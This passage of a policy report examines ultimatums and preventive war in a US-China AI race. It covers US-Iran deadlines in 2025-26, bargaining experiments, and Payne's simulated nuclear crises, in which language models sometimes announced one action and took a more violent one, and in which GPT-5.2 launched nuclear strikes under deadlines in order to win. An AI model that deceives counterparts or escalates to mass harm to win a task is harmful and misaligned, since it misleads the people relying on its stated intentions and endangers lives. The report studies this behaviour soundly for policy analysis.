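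Later that month Trump gave Iran a few days to return to talks, but American officials doubted that anyone in Tehran could agree to a deal. Axios' *Trump gives Iran days to end power struggle, return to peace talks* (2026) described generals and negotiators openly at odds, with neither side able to reach the new supreme leader. A government in that state can miss a deadline without having decided to stall. By June Iran had repeatedly let response dates pass, and it was offering to suspend enrichment for 10 years while the United States demanded at least 20, as i24NEWS's *US and Iran discuss nuclear issues as negotiations remain in flux* reported.

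American forces struck again on 10 June, hours after Trump warned Iran to finalise a deal, and a memorandum followed on 17 June. Its main terms, according to Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026), were that Iran would at minimum dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. Washington could reverse a waiver with a signature, whereas Iran would need months of enrichment to undo dilution. The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July after Iran attacked commercial ships in the strait.

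By late November the talks had stalled over the stockpile. Washington wanted written guarantees, and Araghchi asked what the point was of an agreement that would be broken two months later, according to Republic World's *'Risk of Renewed Conflict'*. Trump called Iran's negotiators "professional tap dancers" and suggested he would give them until the new year, CBS News' *Iran War Updates* reported. On 1 December he announced that the United States no longer needed an agreement. Iran refused to discuss its nuclear programme until the Americans lifted their naval blockade, according to India TV's *Trump rules out deal with Iran*.

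Both governments now have grounds to think that waiting helps them. The blockade works like the penalty for delay in the stalling model, because each month costs Iran more. Iran's consumer prices were 88.7% higher in October than a year earlier, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'*, and its chief negotiator warned that the country would not tolerate the blockade indefinitely.

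The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control on 3 January, which will give them more influence over war funding. IBTimes UK's *Trump Delays Iran Decision to January* reported in early December that Trump was delaying further action until the new year, though he hadn't linked the delay to Congress.

#### What the deadlines achieved

The threat of war and a failing economy probably helped bring Iran to the negotiating table in 2025. The 60-day limit itself produced no concession on enrichment, but it gave Israel and the United States a public justification for an attack. The attack stopped most enrichment, but it also meant losing track of the uranium. In late November 2026, Trump said the United States had seen no real activity at Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site near Natanz (Rai, 2026, *US could hit Iran's Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site if strikes resume*).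 Eighteen months after the first deadline expired, Iran and the United States still had no settlement on the stockpile that Washington had set out to remove.

Since March 2025 Trump had set at least seven time limits. Attacks followed three of them, and an extension, a ceasefire or more talks followed another three. The seventh, at the new year, had not yet expired in early December. A target judging only by this record would have put the chance of attack at about one half.

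### How the cases compare with the models

| Case | Whom time favoured | How fast power was shifting | Retaliation feared | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1941 | United States | Over two or three years, as oil ran down and the American fleet grew | Yes, but Japan hoped for a short conventional war | Attack by the declining state |
| Cuba, 1962 | Soviet Union at the missile sites, though the American invasion force also grew | Within days | Yes, with nuclear weapons on both sides | Delay of six days, then concessions by both sides |
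| United States and China, 1963–64 | China | Over more than a decade | A wider war in Asia, not yet a Chinese nuclear reply | Restraint |
| Soviet Union, 1985–90 | United States and its allies | Over a decade or more | Yes, with nuclear weapons on both sides | Large concessions by the declining state |
| Iran, 2003 to June 2025 | Iran in enrichment, while Israel feared losing its chance to strike | Over years, then months | Yes, by missiles and armed groups | Delay, an agreement in 2015, then attack |
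| Iran, February to December 2026 | Each side has grounds to think it is favoured | Over months | Yes, against American bases and Gulf oil | Attack, ceasefires and deadlock |

Japan fits the theory of preventive war best. Its leaders expected a steep decline and ever worse peace terms, so they attacked while they still had some chance. The theory doesn't explain why they so badly misjudged how much they would lose in a war. The American decision not to strike China also fits, because the expected shift was slow and a strike would have delayed it by only a few years.

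The Soviet retreat is consistent with the models but is only a weak test of them. Because nuclear war would be so destructive, the models rule out a Soviet attack, but they can't explain why Moscow conceded so much for so little. That explanation comes from the history of Gorbachev's government and the debate over its ideas.

In the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev's changing demands match the stalling model. The one-day limit is harder to assess because Kennedy made a secret concession and appears to have been ready to extend the limit.

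Iran fits the stalling model up to 2025, but it fits the simple deadline model poorly after that. It still refused the American terms after the threatened punishment was carried out twice. One explanation is that ending enrichment, and perhaps meeting further demands on missiles and allies, would have been nearly as bad for Iran's leaders as war.

Another reason for Iran's leaders to refuse was that conceding might not have protected them. Suppose conceding is a loss of 1 and punishment a loss of 2. If the target expects a 60% chance of punishment when it refuses and none when it concedes, its expected loss is 1.2 from refusing and 1 from conceding, so it concedes. If it still expects a 30% chance of punishment after conceding, its expected loss from conceding rises to 1.6, so it refuses. The American withdrawal from the 2015 agreement and the attacks during talks gave Tehran reasons to fear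 that it would be punished even if it conceded. A state that uses AI superiority to attack a rival during negotiations would probably make its next ultimatum less effective, however strong it had become.

Neither case between two nuclear-armed states ended in an attack. The shift in Cuba was fast but changed the overall balance little, and the large Soviet decline took decades. None of the five governments faced the situation that matters for AI, in which a rival's lead might grow within months until the government's own nuclear deterrent no longer worked.

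## Experiments with people and language models under deadlines

In an experiment, researchers can run the same negotiation with and without a deadline and compare the results, whereas nobody can rerun the Cuban missile crisis without its one-day limit. But the experiments are much less realistic. The people in them stood to lose only small sums of money, and the language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) had nothing to lose.

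### Bargaining for money against the clock

"The Deadline Effect in Bargaining" (Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker, 1988) reported experiments in which people negotiated within a time limit. Agreements clustered near the end. Other results, such as the terms of the deal, depended much more on the details of the game, according to *Bargaining under a deadline* (Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth, 2003). That paper also cites a sample of civil lawsuits in which 70% settled in the last 30 days before the trial and 13% on the day itself. A leader that has heard nothing by day 50 of its 60-day ultimatum should therefore infer little from the silence.

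Gneezy and colleagues tested whether a deadline also changes the terms of a deal. Pairs of players divided 25 tokens worth five cents each. The proposer made an offer, and if the responder rejected it, the proposer had to raise it by at least one token or end the game, which left both with nothing. A proposer who cares only about money will always raise the offer, because keeping one token is better than keeping none, so in theory the responder can keep refusing until offered 24.

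A deadline reverses the prediction. The proposer can wait until the last second to make an offer, when refusing it means getting nothing, so in theory the proposer keeps 24 tokens.

The 96 participants, mostly students from Boston-area universities, each played 25 games with randomly changing partners. Their agreements and earnings are below, with failure rates and earnings per game calculated from the paper's counts.

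| Time limit | Games | Ended without a deal | Average accepted offer | Proposer's earnings per game | Responder's earnings per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 13% | 13.3 tokens | 10.2 | 11.7 |
| Three minutes | 450 | 20% | 11.5 tokens | 10.8 | 9.2 |
| One minute | 450 | 22% | 10.5 tokens | 11.3 | 8.2 |

The deadlines moved the terms in the direction that theory predicts, but by only two or three tokens rather than 23. They also caused more negotiations to end without a deal. Proposers got a bigger share of fewer deals, so the one-minute limit raised their earnings by only 11% and cut responders' earnings by 30%.

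The proposer resembles a leader that decides what to demand and when, although here the experimenters set the deadline. When a game failed, the players lost only the tokens they might have won. If the proposer had also lost eight tokens in each failed game, and everyone had played the same way, it would have been no better off with the three-minute limit than with no limit. For a leader that might end up in a nuclear war if its ultimatum failed, even a small increase in the failure rate could outweigh better terms.

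Some proposers carried out a threat that should be empty in theory. Without a deadline, they could always have earned something by raising their offer, yet they walked away from 38 of the 300 games. They did so after only 4 of 166 refusals of 12 tokens, but when responders refused 13, slightly more than half the total, proposers walked away 25 times out of 128. People will sometimes give up earnings to punish a demand they think is unfair, so a government could be making a mistake if it dismisses a threat because carrying it out would hurt the threatener. A leader could also be wrong to assume that a target will accept anything better than punishment.

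In another version, a proposer who couldn't agree with one responder could turn to a second. The average accepted offer was 10.6 tokens without a deadline and 8.5 with a three-minute one. By the last five games, when players had more experience, it had fallen to 7.1. Time pressure seems to work best for a party that has an alternative. This fits the condition Zhou and van Wyk took from negotiation research, that delay works only against an opponent with no good alternative.

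Later work is less clear about whether deadlines produce last-minute deals or just more failures. In Karagözoğlu and Kocher's *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines*, first proposals, concessions and settlements were very similar whatever the time limit. Shorter limits led to more disagreement, especially when opening proposals clashed. They also increased the share of agreements reached at the last moment, but this effect disappeared once the researchers included failed negotiations. In the 60-day example, the leader wants the project stopped and the target wants to continue it, so they would start about as far apart as possible.

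The registration for a further experiment, *Bargaining and Deadlines*, cites an earlier study from the same laboratory in which about a quarter of negotiations failed even though a deal would have benefited both sides. The new experiment assigns 96 people to each of four versions, which differ in whether players know each other's situation and whether they lose anything by delaying. This should help separate failures caused by hidden information from those that happen even when both sides can see that a deal is available.

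### Shifting power in the laboratory

In those experiments, neither side grew stronger while the other waited. In Dustin Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), paid volunteers repeatedly divided a resource while their bargaining strength changed. Tingley, a political scientist, varied how likely the game was to continue for another round.

Repeated dealings usually help people cooperate, because each can punish the other for cheating. But the theory of commitment problems predicts that a player who is about to become weaker, like the patient declining state in the earlier worked example, has more reason to fight at once if the game is likely to go on. Tingley's results supported this prediction, as players wasted more of what they could have shared when further rounds were more likely.

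This is probably the best evidence that commitment problems affect how real people behave, not just rational states in models. But the volunteers knew their strength would change, while a government has to guess whether an AI lead will grow. The volunteers also didn't have to fear that fighting would destroy them, which is the main reason for a nuclear-armed state to hold back.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

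In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran a tournament in which language models played two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had the better nuclear arsenal and the other had the larger army. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

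A turn had three phases. Each model first assessed the situation and its opponent's credibility, then forecast the opponent's next move. Finally, it announced an intended action and chose its actual one, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither saw the other's choice until the turn was over.

The models chose from 30 actions adapted from the "escalation ladder" of the American strategist Herman Kahn. Each action had a numerical value, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. Complete surrender was −95, a return to pre-crisis positions 0, all-out conventional war 100, a first battlefield nuclear strike 450, a threat to destroy cities 850, and full nuclear war 1,000.

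After each turn, territory shifted towards the side that had chosen the higher action, in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A lead of five points won the game outright. A threat against cities counted as only 350 until one side had used a nuclear weapon, so that threats alone would not win much territory. Any nuclear-level choice carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident, in which the program replaced it with an action one to three steps higher and told only the side affected.

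### What happened when the games had deadlines

Nine games were open-ended, meaning they could run for up to 40 turns. The other twelve had limits of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the limit won. The table's win counts exclude games between copies of the same model.

| Model | Wins–losses, open-ended | Wins–losses, deadline | Average action value, open-ended | Average action value, deadline |
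|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 183 | 180 |

Under deadlines, GPT-5.2's win rate rose from 0% to 75%, while Claude's fell from 100% to 33%. In its news release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), King's College London called "the deadline effect" one of the study's most policy-relevant findings.

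In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 usually held back and lost ground. Against the other two models, it used a nuclear weapon in one of four open-ended games and in all eight games with a deadline. The median of its highest action in each game was 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. On the last turn of a 15-turn contest over mineral deposits, it was behind Claude. It reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover", launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

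GPT-5.2's opponents often mispredicted its moves. In a game with a 12-turn limit, Claude was about one point short of outright victory on turn 11 and forecast that GPT-5.2 would do no more than stage a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened Claude's cities and won. Gemini likewise forecast a conventional attack just before GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear one. If governments behaved like this, a leader could not predict from 58 quiet days what the target would do on day 59.

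The other two models hardly changed. Claude's average action value rose by 11 points and Gemini's fell by 3. Claude's win rate fell mainly because GPT-5.2 had changed. Three of Claude's four losses under deadlines were to GPT-5.2, and those games make up half of GPT-5.2's wins under deadlines. The deadline effect therefore comes largely from one model, and the two most-quoted win rates partly count the same games.

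The samples are also small. If deadlines made no difference and GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its twelve games against other models, a split as uneven as 0–4 and 6–2 would occur about 6% of the time. The change in its use of nuclear weapons, from one game in four to eight in eight, is harder to attribute to chance, since a split that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. Payne acknowledged that 21 games were too few to establish all his findings with statistical confidence.

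### Whether the deadline caused the change

Payne used different stories for the open-ended games and the deadline games. The open-ended games used three, a test of leadership in an alliance and two contests between a rising and a declining power. The deadline games used four others, some of which pushed hard towards nuclear war. The instructions for the "first strike" story included a warning that the side that hesitated faced total annihilation. Those for the "regime survival" story referred to the taboo on nuclear weapons but also contained the line "all options must be considered". Payne conceded in a footnote that he couldn't fully separate the effect of time from the effect of the stories.

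Two details suggest that time mattered anyway. Payne reports that GPT-5.2 had already played the first-strike story in rounds that did not enforce the deadline, and had held back even though the instructions said its survival depended on attacking first. He also quotes it still trying to avoid nuclear use on turn 40 of a game over mineral deposits, a story that had a 15-turn limit in the tournament. These are his closest comparisons of one story with and without an enforced deadline, but he doesn't give separate results for them.

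Other details weigh against the deadline as the explanation. Half of the deadline games ended more than two turns before the limit. Gemini launched a full nuclear war on turn 4 of a 15-turn game, so this wasn't a last-minute gamble. The open-ended games also had a limit, a 40-turn maximum that the models knew about. On the last turn of one of them, Claude announced a move worth 175 and chose one worth 850.

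*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), a study of ordinary negotiations between language models, suggests that urgent wording may matter more than time itself. The models coped well with a limit on the number of turns but poorly with one measured in seconds. They closed more deals when every turn included a countdown of the remaining time than when the deadline was mentioned only once. They closed even more when every turn instead included a vague reminder that the deadline was approaching and that they should act with urgency, without the time left. Payne's deadline stories were full of such language, for example that the chance to strike first was "closing rapidly".

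A better test would run all seven stories with and without an enforced limit and repeat each game dozens of times. Payne has published his code, so other researchers could do this.

### What the game rewarded

None of the models chose any of the eight options for conceding ground. Their mildest action was to return to their starting positions, which they did 45 times, in about 7% of their choices. Payne (2026) called this perhaps the most alarming result in *Shall we play a game?*, an essay for his university.

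The game's rules explain much of this. A side that chose a concession lost territory unless its opponent conceded at least as much, and the two sides could not sign a treaty or offer each other payments. Khrushchev withdrew his missiles in return for a pledge and a secret promise about Turkey, but a model in this game could not make such a trade. Payne did let the models propose a ceasefire, and none did. But a proposal scored −15, so it carried an immediate penalty.

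The scoring also made last-minute gambles attractive. Suppose a failed nuclear gamble is N times as bad for a player as losing the game. A player that is otherwise certain to lose should gamble if its chance of success is greater than 1 − 1/N. If nuclear war is no worse than losing, N is 1, and even a tiny chance is enough. If nuclear war is a hundred times as bad, the gamble has to be more than 99% likely to work. The instructions included a reminder of how terrible nuclear war would be, but the score reflected only the damage to each side's forces.

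The models may have given it some weight anyway. GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a less severe choice, and it described its strikes as limited to military targets. Claude never went beyond threatening cities. Payne thinks that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from its training on human feedback, which uses people's ratings to steer a model's behaviour, and that the deadline overcame that restraint. He says he can't prove this from outside OpenAI.

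Another difference from the 60-day example is that the game's rules set the time limits. The models also issued their own ultimata. On the last turn of one deadline game, Gemini threatened GPT-5.2 with a full nuclear attack on its cities unless it stopped all operations at once. But the game's deadline was the same for both sides, and the player who was behind when it arrived lost for good. A target given 60 days to comply will still exist on day 61 and can negotiate, rebuild or retaliate. The games more closely resemble the position of a target that expects to fall permanently behind by some date, such as the start of an intelligence explosion. GPT-5.2's behaviour matches what the theory of preventive war predicts for that case. But the theory also predicts that the prospect of nuclear destruction would hold most governments back, and the game largely removed that restraint.

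Payne also counts the scenarios about rising and declining powers as support for theories of shifting power, because in every one of those games the models talked about acting before an opportunity closed. But Claude's reasoning cited the scenario's explicit statement that the opportunity might not come again, and the rules did not make the "rising" state stronger from turn to turn. Tingley's experiment is a much better test of these theories because his volunteers actually faced a change in strength.

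The figures on threats are also hard to interpret. The models made 285 conditional threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and opponents reduced their level of force on the next turn after 27% of them. We can't tell whether the threats helped, hurt or made no difference without knowing how often opponents reduced force when nobody had threatened them.

In Payne's study, opponents backed off 25% of the time after any nuclear-level move, including warnings. After actual nuclear use, the rate was 18% by one of his counts and 14% by another, which covers only 28 cases. Payne's essay and press reports such as Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* instead describe 25% as the rate after a nuclear attack.

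### Other tests of language models

The largest related test had no deadlines, but it helps show how far to trust the tournament. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) contains 151 short scenarios about nuclear crises, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, each answered every question five times by choosing from a fixed list of options, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

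In Jensen and colleagues' crisis scenarios, each model chose to use a nuclear weapon in less than 2% of its answers and threatened to in 8% to 22%. Payne found nuclear use in 95% of games. Much of the gap arises because the first study counted single answers and the second counted whole games, which had about 31 decisions each across both sides. If each decision carried a 1.9% chance of nuclear use, the highest rate that Jensen and colleagues recorded, about 45% of games would include at least one strike. Small risks per decision add up over a long crisis, so a government that stalls also lengthens the period in which one bad decision could start a war.

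In the same test, Jensen and colleagues added sentences to some questions saying that the state's survival was at risk and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. This made GPT-5.2 choose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 4.2 percentage points more often. The largest increase was 8.3 points, for DeepSeek's model, and five of the eight models showed no clear change. Frightening language alone therefore affected GPT-5.2 much less than the whole deadline package did in the tournament, although the comparison is rough because a single multiple-choice question is a very different task from a 15-turn game.

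Models often changed their answers when asked the same question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions (47% for GPT-5.2), and in about a quarter of cases a model chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. Payne's tournament had just a few games for each pair of models under each condition, so some of its results would probably change if he ran the same games again.

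The models also looked more willing to compromise when they could write their own answers. Jensen and colleagues offered "None of the above" in a sample of questions and asked what the model would recommend instead. On arms control, models took this option in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating under certain conditions. Payne's models couldn't choose a conditional deal, so their failure to concede may be due more to the options they were given than to the models themselves.

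Newer models also respond to changes in wording. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a dispute between allies over Greenland. All eight took more hostile steps, such as economic pressure or military posturing, after the researchers primed them to think about coercion. An appeal to norms strongly reduced such steps. The study involved allies and no nuclear weapons, so it can't confirm Payne's findings, but it makes it less likely that sensitivity to framing was peculiar to the models he used.

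Touchent (2026) notes in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* that Payne ran all his games in English. When Touchent had models reason in Japanese, some recommended a nuclear strike far less often. A Chinese and an American official who asked the same model about the same ultimatum, each in their own language, could therefore receive different advice.

### How people and models compare

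Under time limits, people in these experiments made more last-minute deals or failed to agree more often, while one of the three models in Payne's tournament became much more violent. Different rules could account for this contrast. Gneezy's players could split 25 tokens, and both lost if they didn't, whereas the simulated crises always produced a winner. No human group has played the tournament for comparison, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers either.

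In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues directly compared national-security experts with language models by giving both the same war game about a crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the people. Touchent quotes weaker wording from the study, that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and that changes in the scenario significantly affected them. Those models are now more than two years old, and the experts knew that nobody would die in the game.

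The experiments with people seem a better guide than those with language models for forecasting what a government would do, because they show that commitment problems and deadlines affect human choices even when the stakes are small. But a student who walks away from 60 cents doesn't have to answer to generals or voters, and hasn't spent years building what the other player wants shut down. The experiments are much better evidence for the direction of an effect, such as more failures under shorter deadlines, than for its size.

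The evidence on language models matters more directly if governments consult them. Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but models could still advise those humans. Payne told Axios that militaries already use language models for decision support and that he expects this to increase. A leader's staff might ask one model whether to extend the 60-day deadline, and the target's staff might ask another whether to let it pass. If one of those models became much more aggressive as the date approached, testing it only on crises without a deadline would miss the problem.

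Staff might also ask a model to play the rival. Jensen and colleagues found that the models' answers depended heavily on which country they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time for North Korea and about 10% of the time for the United States. In a sample of answers about China, a quarter mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Such answers reflect public doctrine and may be a reasonable guide to what Chinese officials would say. But the officials' actions under an ultimatum would depend on private judgments, including whether they think China is catching up, which neither kind of experiment measures.

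## How large the AI lead is and whether it is closing or growing

Most estimates published in 2026 put the best Chinese AI models four to eight months behind the best American ones. The estimates differ on whether that lag is shrinking. They also mostly measure model quality, which is only part of what a state would bring to a confrontation.

The US and British governments run their own tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a newer model from a Beijing company. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares only hacking skills.

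Epoch AI, a research organisation, compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer. Its *Open-weight models* lists the results over time. Most Chinese companies release their best models as open weights, according to *China's AI runs on American chips*, an article by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. How far open models lag behind closed ones is therefore a reasonable stand-in for how far China lags behind the US, though some American models are open too.

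| Source | Date in 2026 | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro with the best American models, five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May | Open with closed models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 with American models, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 with American models, cyber tasks | About 4 months |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
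| Epoch AI | October | GLM-5.3 with closed models, cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |
| 80,000 Hours | December | Best Chinese with best American models, dozens of tests | About 6.5 months |

AISI had measured a cyber lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so its latest figure suggests that the followers are catching up. Epoch's general measure of the lag grew slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. AISI warned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. Epoch's longer cyber lag in October fits that warning, but the two organisations use different tests. Across these figures, the lag has ranged from three to ten months since early 2025, with no clear trend.

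### Why the estimates differ

The measured size of the lead depends heavily on how hard the test is. CAISI estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, on a scale where a score 400 points higher means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. But on one of CAISI's mathematics tests both models scored 96%, because the test was too easy to show a difference between them.

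Easy tests can hide a large gap. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek report, states that Kimi K3, released in July by the Chinese company Moonshot, practically matched Anthropic's most advanced model. Businessweek asked seven models to build a website for a fictional coffee shop, and most of them got every function right. When the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 on hacking, it did better than GLM-5.2 but fell well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

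Developers can also tune a model to well-known public tests. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, compared with eight months on CAISI's tests, which CAISI had committed to in advance and which included some that are not public. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concluded that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Other errors could exaggerate the gap. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

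These comparisons also cover only models that outsiders can test. A government with access to a company's unreleased systems might have a larger lead than the published figures show, or a smaller one if its rival is hiding more.

### Computing power, industry and the armed forces

The two countries are much further apart in computing power than in model quality. 80,000 Hours puts American computing power at roughly 16 times China's. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a survey on a financial news site based on secondhand figures, cites a projection that the largest American technology companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, against $102 billion for their Chinese counterparts. It gives growth rates of about 76% for the American companies and just over 80% for the Chinese ones. If both rates continued for another year, American spending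 would still be about seven times as high.

China does better in other areas. Heffernan reports that it leads in installing industrial robots and has been expanding the electricity supply for data centres quickly. A country that runs good models in many factories could gain more from AI than one with better models that few firms use. Chinese models are also cheap. In AISI's tests, tasks that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could both reliably solve cost $12.50 each with Opus and $0.28 with DeepSeek, at advertised prices. El Financiero names Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase among the American firms that have adopted Chinese models.

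Nobody publishes a comparable measure of military adoption. The cyber tests come closest, but AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders. The country with weaker models might use them more widely in military planning, logistics or drones, and could then gain more military benefit from AI than its rival. Officials therefore can't infer much about how a fight would go from a six-month US lead in models.

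### How a lag becomes a ratio

The earlier example of a six-month lag follows from a general formula. If capability doubles every D months and the follower repeats the leader's progress L months later, the leader's capability is 2^(L/D) times the follower's.

| Lag | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 6.5 months | 1.8 | 3.1 | 9.5 | 91 |
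| 9 months | 2.2 | 4.8 | 23 | 512 |

A follower's lag in months can therefore shrink while the leader's advantage in power grows. The midpoints of AISI's ranges for the lag are 8 months for 2025 and 5.5 months for 2026. With a steady doubling time of four months, the leader's advantage would have shrunk from a factor of 4 to a factor of 2.6. If the doubling time had halved to two months over the same period, the advantage would have grown to a factor of 6.7. The advantage stays the same only if the lag shrinks in proportion to the doubling time. In the bargaining models, a follower whose relative power is falling is a declining state.

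The length of a lead in months can correspond only loosely to its size in benchmark points. Epoch equates its four-month average lag with 8 points on its index of general capability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2, with a score of 51 on another index, had matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model had by then reached 60.

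Whether and how fast capability doubles also depends on how it is measured. If capability means the odds of solving CAISI's tasks, GPT-5.5's odds are 14 times those of a model about eight months behind, which implies a doubling roughly every two months. Measured in points on the same scale, the same progress is linear, with no need for capability to double. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes this point about chess ratings, which rise steadily while the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially.

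So a ratio of 14 doesn't mean 14 times the military strength. The better model adds nothing against a power grid if both states' models can find every flaw in the grid's software, but a small difference in the score could decide the outcome if only the leader's model can find the flaw that matters.

### What closes the gap and what widens it

China's models are better than its computing power would suggest, probably in part because of distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Heffernan cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that a 16-fold advantage in computing power should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation by Chinese companies cuts that lead roughly in half.

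That estimate treats each doubling of computing power as worth a little over three months. It also implies that the United States could widen its lead considerably without inventing anything. If capability doubles every four months, a 6.5-month lead means 3.1 times the capability, and a 13-month lead means 9.5 times. But American companies can't completely block imitation while they sell access to their models, and the estimate depends on how well an index of test scores reflects the capabilities that distillation passes on.

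Published research and skilled researchers also help the follower. 80,000 Hours notes that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and that more of them now stay there to work. Chips matter most if imitation becomes harder. According to Heffernan, critics accuse Moonshot of training partly on restricted American chips in third countries such as Thailand, an accusation China's embassy called entirely unfounded. Stealing a finished model would close the gap at once, but the thief would fall behind again unless it could also match the leader's research or keep stealing.

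In late November, Ahmed (2026) forecast in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation would widen China's lag to as much as nine months. This is a technology journalist's forecast, and the measured lags hadn't reached nine months by December. But a Chinese planner could reasonably fear this outcome, since the American government and a few American companies control much of what China's progress depends on.

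If a Chinese company took the lead and still published its models, American developers could download them and build on them. American companies keep most of their best models closed, so their lead is harder to copy. China could protect a lead by no longer publishing models, but its companies would lose some of the foreign users they now attract.

### The case for and against rapid acceleration

AI now does part of the work of improving AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying snippets of code out of a chatbot to using agents that write and edit entire files. If this feedback makes progress much faster, the doubling time in the formula falls and a lag of a few months matters far more.

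*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) sets out when AI progress would accelerate by itself, with no additional researchers or chips. Earlier discoveries make the next one easier or, more often, harder to find, while more capable AI speeds up the search. Each effect has an elasticity, here the percentage change in the rate of discovery when algorithms become 1% more efficient. Progress accelerates by itself if the two elasticities add up to more than 1.

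Suppose that earlier discoveries contribute 0.5 and the help from AI contributes 0.3. The total is 0.8, and the growth rate falls over time unless companies keep adding people or chips. If the help from AI doubles to 0.6, the total is 1.1 and growth speeds up.

Using Epoch's capability index, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that this condition holds only if each additional point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reported gains since coding agents appeared give a rough estimate of about 9% per point, so the feedback isn't yet strong enough, but the team thinks it has been getting stronger. In a note for their research organisation, METR (2026), two members of the team call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

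Even at a 9% return per point, an eight-point lead would make the leading country's researchers about twice as productive as the follower's if each side used only its own models. This estimate is rough because it combines two uncertain figures, and Chinese engineers who can use American models are at less of a disadvantage. But it suggests that a lead could help a country stay ahead well before any self-sustaining acceleration begins.

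There are good reasons to expect limits on how much AI can speed up AI research. Researchers need chips to test ideas, and AI may help with only some of their work. High-quality data could run short. Cunningham and colleagues point out that algorithmic progress has historically depended on ever more computing power, and that electricity and money may limit how fast computing power grows. These bottlenecks would slow both countries, though a shortage of chips for experiments would probably hurt China more.

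Outside observers might not notice when AI progress becomes self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) borrows the reproduction number from the study of epidemics. If each improvement leads to further improvements worth 80% as much in the next development cycle, an initial gain of 10 adds up to 50 in total. If they are worth 120% as much, the gains keep growing, but the first few cycles look alike either way. Rapid progress can also come from more chips and people without any self-amplification. A government watching only the lag could therefore miss the start of an intelligence explosion or mistake other rapid progress for one.

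#### How fast the loop can turn

Ord examined the most extreme possibility, in which a model of AI progress reaches infinity at a finite date. Many economic models predict this once growth is faster than exponential. He objected that these models treat improvement as continuous, ignoring the time each generation of AI takes to design and train the next, which he calls the generation time.

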